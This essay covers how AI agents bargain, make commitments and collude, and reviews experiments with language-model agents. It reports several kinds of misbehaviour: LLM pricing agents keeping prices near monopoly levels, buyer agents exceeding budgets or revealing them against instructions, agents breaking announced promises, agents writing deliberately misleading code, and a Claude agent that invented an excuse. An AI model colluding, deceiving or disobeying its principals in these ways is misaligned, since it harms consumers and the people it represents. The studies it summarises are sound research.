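An agent can compromise by accepting a greedy demand only some of the time. If the other agent demands 8, accepting with probability 60% gives it 4.8 on average, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. If it demands 6, accepting with probability 80% also gives it 4.8. The two agents with different ideas of fairness would then reach a deal four times out of five instead of never. However, the rule discourages greed only if the other agent knows about it before choosing its demand, so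 it does not help against an agent that has already committed to a demand without checking for such a rule.

Private information causes some failures too. Suppose the towels are worth €14,000 to the hotel, and making them costs the supplier either €8,000 or €12,000, with equal probability. Only the supplier knows which. The hotel can commit to one final offer. An offer of €12,000 always succeeds and earns the hotel €2,000. An offer of €8,000 succeeds half the time and earns €3,000 on average, so the hotel makes the low offer, and the sale fails whenever the supplier's costs are high.

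A high-cost supplier could show the hotel its accounts, but the hotel would then offer €12,000 and the supplier would gain nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton's work on conditional information revelation suggests a solution. The supplier's program discloses the accounts only if the hotel's program is bound to pay €13,000 when the accounts show costs of €12,000. The hotel's average gain rises to €3,500, a high-cost supplier earns €1,000, and a low-cost supplier is no worse off. This works only if the hotel's program can verify the accounts.

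### Renegotiation

Two agents that have both committed to 8 are about to lose 10 between them, so both would like to cancel. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models bargainers who know each other well as willing to renegotiate a wasteful outcome, and finds that they agree immediately.

But being able to renegotiate also weakens the commitment. In the house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party would accept, since it will collect nothing if the buyer walks away. Schelling concludes that if everyone involved can join the negotiation, the bet changes nothing. Similarly, a supplier facing a €10,000 cap will ask the hotel's agent to call the manager.

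Schelling suggests that specialised institutions might sell commitments and protect their reputation by never renegotiating. An AI provider could do this by refusing to lift any customer's cap during a negotiation. Each customer would bargain more effectively against people without such a cap, but two customers of the same provider could reach a deadlock that renegotiation would have prevented.

### Safe Pareto improvements

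Principals can also try to make failure less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer use the term *safe Pareto improvement* for new instructions to agents that leave every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played the original game, so the principals do not need to predict how the bargaining will go.

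In the game with demands of 8, the hotel and the supplier might agree in advance that if both agents commit, the supplier will still sell the hotel a small trial order worth 1 to each side. They instruct their agents to bargain as if the trial order were worth nothing, so each agent still commits 60% of the time. In the 36% of cases where both commit, each side now gets 1 instead of 0, which raises each side's expected payoff from 3.2 to 3.56.

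The main objection is that the agents may not bargain as before. If they take the trial order into account, committing becomes less risky, and each agent commits 75% of the time. The main deal then fails in 56% of negotiations and each side's expected payoff is only 2.75, so an improvement that was supposed to be safe has made both sides worse off. Each principal therefore needs evidence that the other's agent ignores the trial order, and a principal may be tempted to install one that takes it into account.

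The principals could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. For example, one trial order might be worth 1.5 to the hotel and 0.5 to the supplier, and another might be worth the reverse. That dispute is less dangerous than the original one because failing to settle it leaves them no worse off than they were at the start.

### Side payments that backfire

The contracts in the previous section needed both signatures, but outcomes can be worse if each side makes binding promises separately. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study players who, before a game, can promise each other payments that depend on how everyone plays. They find that the result is not always efficient, even if everyone knows everything relevant and contracts cost nothing.

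The Prisoner's Dilemma between the supplier and the hotel illustrates the problem. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A side that defects gains 2 but gives up the other's payment of 2.1, so both cooperate.

However, the supplier can do better with a different promise. It offers to return anything the hotel pays it for cooperating, which cancels the hotel's promise. It also offers 1.1 to the hotel if the hotel cooperates while the supplier defects. The game becomes:

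| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Supplier defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The supplier now does better by defecting, whatever the hotel does. The hotel expects this and cooperates, because cooperating gets it 1.1 and defecting gets it 1. The supplier has paid the hotel to accept shoddy towels, and their combined payoff has fallen from 6 to 5.

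The hotel could use the same trick. The two sides' payoffs never total more than 6, so whatever they have promised, at least one of them gets 3 or less. That side could get 3.9 by switching to a different promise. So no fixed pair of promises is stable, including the pair that leads to cooperation.

A contract that takes effect only when both sides accept it avoids this problem because neither side can change the game alone. The timing of offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who take turns making binding offers can reach some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers do not support. Platforms that let AI agents make commitments should therefore offer joint contracts as well as tools with which each agent can bind itself.

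### Threats and extortion

Most people would welcome the threat of a penalty for sending shoddy towels, but the same technology can support threats that benefit only the person who makes them.

Suppose the company that runs the hotel's booking system demands an extra €5,000 and threatens to switch the system off in August. A shutdown would cost the hotel €20,000 and the company €2,000 in lost fees. The hotel can ignore an ordinary threat, because the company would gain nothing by carrying it out. But if the company has set up a program it can no longer stop, which will switch the system off unless the money arrives, the hotel does better to pay. The company then gains €5,000 without carrying out its threat.

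A threat needs a commitment behind it if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Schelling distinguishes such a threat from a warning about something the party giving it would want to do anyway, such as a shop's announcement that it will cut its prices if a competitor does.

The hotel's best defence is to commit first. If its payment software pays only invoices that match a signed contract, and nobody can change this before August, a threat would cost the company €2,000 and bring it nothing. This works only if the company knows about the rule before it starts its own program. If each side commits without knowing about the other's commitment, the shutdown goes ahead and both lose. A court might order the company to compensate the hotel, but not until after the summer.

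*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives older examples of this defence. An English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave pirates less reason to demand it. A secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can tell whether a threat has worked.

The secret ballot also illustrates a drawback of readable programs. If others can read an agent's code, the agent can prove that it will cooperate, but an extortionist can also verify that it has obeyed a threat and check in advance whether it would give in. Agents therefore need a firm policy on threats before they show each other their code.

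Safe Pareto improvements might help here too. The hotel could build an agent that cares as much about losing a worthless digital token as about losing the booking system, in the hope that extortionists will threaten the token instead. If they then carry out the threat, the hotel loses nothing valuable. As with the trial order, the extortionist has to believe that the agent would pay just as readily to save the token.

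### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

Even a commitment that works perfectly for the parties may be bad for other people. Suppose two shops sell identical towels that cost them €10 each, and 100 customers would each pay up to €20. If both charge €20, each sells 50 towels and makes a profit of €500. A shop that cuts its price to €19 attracts all 100 customers and makes €900, so the shops keep undercutting each other until the price is close to €10.

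Now suppose that each shop's AI agent is committed to matching any lower price immediately. A shop that cuts its price to €19 still sells only 50 towels and earns €450, so neither shop cuts its price. The promise to match prices costs customers almost €1,000 in total, even though it looks like a favour to them. For the shops, high prices are mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the tools that help a hotel and a supplier trust each other would also help the shops keep prices high.

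Some evidence from real markets is consistent with this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local duopolies, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Brown and MacKay found that faster pricing technology can raise prices for all sellers even when only some have it. A program that reacts to every price cut within minutes works much like a price-matching promise, because competitors know that a cut will win them few customers.

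Researchers dispute why learning algorithms reach high prices in simulations. In work by Calvano and colleagues, simple programs learned to punish price cuts and then return to a high price. Others have found that similar prices can arise because the programs explored too few alternatives, or because of how they learn. Buyers pay the same either way, but only programs that learn to punish price cuts are doing anything like enforcing a cartel.

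### Language models that set prices

Those simple programs needed long training, which made them impractical for most shops. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models reach high prices without such training. Two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or disclose that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

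Fish and colleagues ran the test 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. One prompt reminded the agent that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The other just repeated that profit was important, and it led to higher prices than the first and to profits close to a monopolist's. A company could easily choose the second wording without any thought of collusion.

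The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

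Lee asked what happens when competitors use different models. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four providers with reasoning at its lowest setting. The table shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms captured when all four used the same model.

| Model used by all four firms | Share of the gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
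| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT firms were not competing harder. Their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying.

Mixing models did not generally protect buyers. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with the highest prices. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets because they priced slightly below it and it seldom responded. The firm that raises prices may therefore not be the one that profits, which complicates any rule that assigns blame based on who gained.

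These agents had made no commitments and could change their prices in every round, yet they kept them high. The experiments therefore show that language models can reach high prices without binding themselves, but they do not measure how much worse off buyers would be under binding price-matching.

Buyers who use their own AI agents may also be harmed. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Together they harm consumers without any agreement between them.

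### How competition law treats pricing software

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices, but not high prices as such. Two agents that independently learn to avoid price wars could cost buyers as much as a cartel without breaking the law, because nobody has agreed to anything.

The authorities have mostly pursued cases about a different arrangement, in which competitors give private data to the same software company and follow its recommendations. Lawyers compare this to a wheel in which the software company is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech that these cases depend on whether there is a rim (Glad, in *Old Crime, New Code*).

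RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, settled a civil case with the department in November 2025. The company may now use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement does not ban pricing algorithms. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has since proposed a settlement with another large landlord, and that a court has allowed a group of states to continue their case against RealPage and three landlords.

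Courts have disagreed about how much evidence of a rim (an agreement among the competitors themselves) a lawsuit needs at the start. When Glad spoke, a trial court had dismissed a case brought by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that on 29 July the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit found the guests' claims plausible, though the guests still have to prove them. The guests say that the hotels fed private price and occupancy data into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time, and that room prices rose even while occupancy was falling. The court accepted that using an algorithm is not in itself anticompetitive, but said that software can help competitors coordinate without talking to each other.

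A language model could also become a hub. Glad pointed out that many AI providers train their models on customers' inputs by default. If competitors put confidential data into the same model, and each knows that the data will shape the advice the others get, prosecutors may infer an agreement. Leaving the coordination to AI agents would not protect the competitors, because in Glad's view intent "travels with the human decision" to rely on the system. This is a prosecutor's position, not a ruling. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that no court has tested criminal liability for pricing algorithms, and that a 2015 case ended in a plea deal.

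Readable commitments would probably be legally riskier for sellers than the silent learning in the experiments. If a shop publishes a program that charges €20 as long as the other shop's program does the same, and the other shop publishes a matching one, the exchange looks a lot like an offer and an acceptance. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises companies not to disclose their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. Sellers who follow this advice give up the transparency that program equilibrium requires, but their agents may still learn to keep prices high by watching each other's prices.

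## What experiments with AI agents have found

The theory of commitment describes players who know their payoffs and pursue them without mistakes, but language models sometimes ignore their instructions, misread a situation or cooperate when the theory predicts cheating. Since 2025, several research groups have had models haggle over goods, sign contracts and make promises to each other. The models tested are all older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, so the exact rates reported in these experiments may differ for current models.

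### Keeping to a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew its user's budget and only the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers instructed the buyer's agent to reject any price above the budget and the seller's agent to reject any price below cost. Nine models, the newest from the first half of 2025, played both roles against each other and against themselves, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

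| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Buyers overspent only when the user's budget was below the retail price. The hotel manager similarly allowed €10,000 for towels that usually cost between €13,000 and €16,000. The earlier calculation of who should bear an overspend used a rate of 1% of orders, which is lower than the rate for most of these models. But some of the budgets made a permissible deal impossible, so ordinary users would probably see fewer breaches.

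An agent can also make a poor deal while staying within its budget. When the budget was generous, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the listed price. Often the seller had asked for the buyer's budget early on, the buyer had revealed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller had then raised its price. Buyers also bargained less hard as their budgets grew. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels.

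A low limit makes an agent bargain harder but also makes it more likely to exceed that limit. Users may be able to avoid this trade-off by giving the agent a low target and having separate software, such as a payment mandate, enforce the real maximum. The experiment did not test this, because the budget existed only in the agent's instructions. The sales were simulated, and another language model decided when the two sides had reached a deal.

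Zhu and colleagues' agents did not have to choose a product or a seller. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which buyers' agents also have to search for businesses and question them before buying. Researchers can use it to test whether businesses can manipulate those agents, though its consumers and businesses are synthetic.

### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of using a weaker agent in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. Compared with a baseline in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers who switched to a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers who switched received 7% to 14% less.

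Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and real belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language on the company's chat system, and closed deals without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, but the employees exchanged goods based on the deals made in only one of them. In that market, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other markets, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

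Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. These gaps may be slightly too large, because they come from completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

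The employees with weaker agents do not seem to have noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate preference for Opus. An ordinary customer would see only one set of results, whereas the employees saw all four side by side. A customer who did notice would have little legal recourse, because paying $2 too much is a bad bargain, not a mistake about the terms.

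The instructions given to an agent mattered less than the model it ran on. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more or pay significantly less. Sellers who asked for it got higher prices, but mostly because they had requested higher prices in their interviews.

A large competition run by researchers at MIT suggests that instructions can matter (Vaccaro et al., *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and GPT-4.5 scored the prompts for warmth and dominance. Warm agents tended to do well. Dominant ones tended to win more for themselves when they reached a deal, but dominance was not significantly linked to other outcomes. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways. The entrants were also trying to write the best prompt they could, while Anthropic's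 employees had an interview of less than ten minutes.

Some of the Claude agents made mistakes unrelated to price. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging for two colleagues to share a day with a dog, falsely said that it had been busy moving into a new place. That claim was harmless, but an agent that invented a fact about the goods could expose its principal to a misrepresentation claim, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

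Anthropic tested its own models on its employees, who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat each other. Agents representing competing companies would have more reason to exploit a weak opponent, so the gap between strong and weak models might be larger there.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of play with and without commitment devices. It tested six models, mostly from 2025, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before it answered. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points.

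In the contract version, each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. In the mediator version, they voted on a program that would play for anyone who handed over their move. The program could, for example, cooperate only if everyone had handed over their move, much like the lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example.

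The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents captured, where 0% means that everyone defected and 100% that everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most.

| Device | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
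| New partners, with their recent record | 32% | Not measured |
| The same, with their partners' records too | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best, as commitment theory would suggest. The researchers also prove that repeated play and the fuller kind of reputation can, in principle, support the same cooperative outcomes. The differences therefore reflect how well these models used each mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their move to a mediator even when it was in their interest, which is the main reason contracts did better at first.

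Reputation worked poorly, which is a warning for markets that rely on reviews. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. Showing the models more of the history made the results slightly worse.

A contract could also raise the total payoff while one side gains less than the other, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' theory of contracts between learning agents. Under contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini gained 114% of what it would have gained if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude gained only 56% of what it would have gained in that case, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A principal may therefore gain less from a contract than the average.

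Cooperation rates can differ widely from the 7% baseline. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, without communication or a manager. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated at least 96% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. The game and the partners differed from those in *CoopEval*, and either could explain much of the difference. Contracts have less room to increase cooperation among agents that already cooperate.

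Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so their averages are more reliable than the result for any single combination. Their software also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, which no court does.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

In *CoopEval*, a contract only had to attach payments to a few actions. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate more complicated terms in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two agents cross a small board of red and blue squares. An agent uses up a chip of the matching colour each time it moves onto a square, but one agent has almost only red chips and the other almost only blue ones. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

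On some boards, only one agent needs help. Suppose the blue agent needs one red chip to finish, while the red agent can finish alone with 70 points. If the red agent gives up the chip, it loses 5 points and the blue agent's score rises from 0 to as much as 75. The blue agent can promise something in return, but it may not keep the promise once it has the chip.

Before the first move, the agents had up to eight turns to agree on a contract. In one version, a language model turned their agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the conversation itself was the contract, and the language model read it at each turn to decide whether the contract covered the next move. In a third, a stuck agent could offer some of the points it would earn for reaching the goal in exchange for help.

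The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards. The agents did poorly when only one of them needed help. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. This setup is closer to real contracting than choosing a number in a contract that someone else designed. But each model played only against a copy of itself, which may make it easier to agree on what the words mean. An agent that ran out of chips it had promised under a code contract scored zero for the whole game, a harsher penalty than a court awarding ordinary damages would impose.

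### Language models that write readable programs

Program equilibrium requires each side to understand the other's program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The researchers showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names. It still got 84% right when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

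That accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose two programs play a game with the same payoffs as the towel game, and each tries to cooperate only with cooperators but misjudges its opponent one time in eight. Each would average about 2.9 points against the other. A program that always defects would average only 1.5 against them, because it would get 5 one time in eight and 1 otherwise. This assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, and that nobody writes code designed to mislead an opponent that reads it.

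The researchers also had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, write programs that played against each other. After each ten-round match, each agent could read its opponent's code and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

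In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs soon stopped analysing each other's code and relied on what the opponent had done in earlier rounds. Many became versions of tit for tat. In a simulated population where successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could become stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that only maximised their score took over.

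The experiment shows that language models can read strategic code and write programs that respond to an opponent. It is weaker evidence that readable code causes cooperation, because the agents could see each other's programs in every match, so there was no comparison without that ability. Tit for tat can also sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without reading any code, although in a one-off sale between strangers it would have no previous move to copy.

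### Promises that nothing enforces

When agents only announce what they plan to do, they often do something else. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six single-round games in groups of three to five. The models broke 56.6% of their announcements on average. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 68%.

Not all of the promise-breaking was selfish. When breaking an announcement would benefit the agent, the models broke it 73% of the time if doing so would not harm the group, and 38% of the time if it would. In most cases, the models' written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

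However, the researchers chose each announcement and told the model that the announcement was its own, so that every model faced the same situations. A model may take such an announcement less seriously than one it had actually made.

The same research group removed this weakness in a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five agents played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

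One of the games works like a Prisoner's Dilemma for five people who split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each person gets 3 points after paying. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. If everyone switches, each gets 2.

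GPT-5.2 went back on its announcements 97% of the time in this game, but 15% of the time in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who put in the least effort. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62% depending on the game, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. An agent that has kept its word in one kind of deal may therefore break it in another.

Breaking an announcement did not always harm the other agents. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98% of the time and still earned almost the full 3 points each.

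In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had usually described the deviation beforehand in their private plans. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that most models did not mention breaking a promise. The planning prompt may explain the difference, because it asked agents separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

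Mixing models led to unequal scores in the restaurant game. When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 points and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, and it widened when Llama announced last. It was much smaller in most other games.

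Claude and GPT neither exploited each other nor cooperated. At first, about 90% of their announcements were false. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish, but they were no better off, with 2 points each.

None of these experiments can show how agents would behave if breaking their word could lead to a lawsuit. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer. In some of its prompts the other side has only stated its intentions, and in others it has signed a binding contract with agreed damages. But the contract exists only in the prompt, and it binds the other side rather than the model being tested.

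### Apologies and compensation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do after a betrayal, using the newest models in these studies: GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers told two copies of a model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked both for their next move. They ran 8,640 games between August and October 2026.

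The agents' apologies were a poor guide to their behaviour. Mistral apologised after its opponent had exploited it, and then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude apologised even when both sides had cooperated.

In one version, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on part of the other's penalty. This should make the apology more believable, since an insincere agent has less reason to accept a penalty. After one side had cheated the other, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation in the next round, but those from Claude and Mistral did not.

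However, the compensation only changed the penalties that the agents saw before their next move. The game ended after that move, and nobody collected anything. By contrast, a supplier that offered a refund for shoddy towels would have to pay it.
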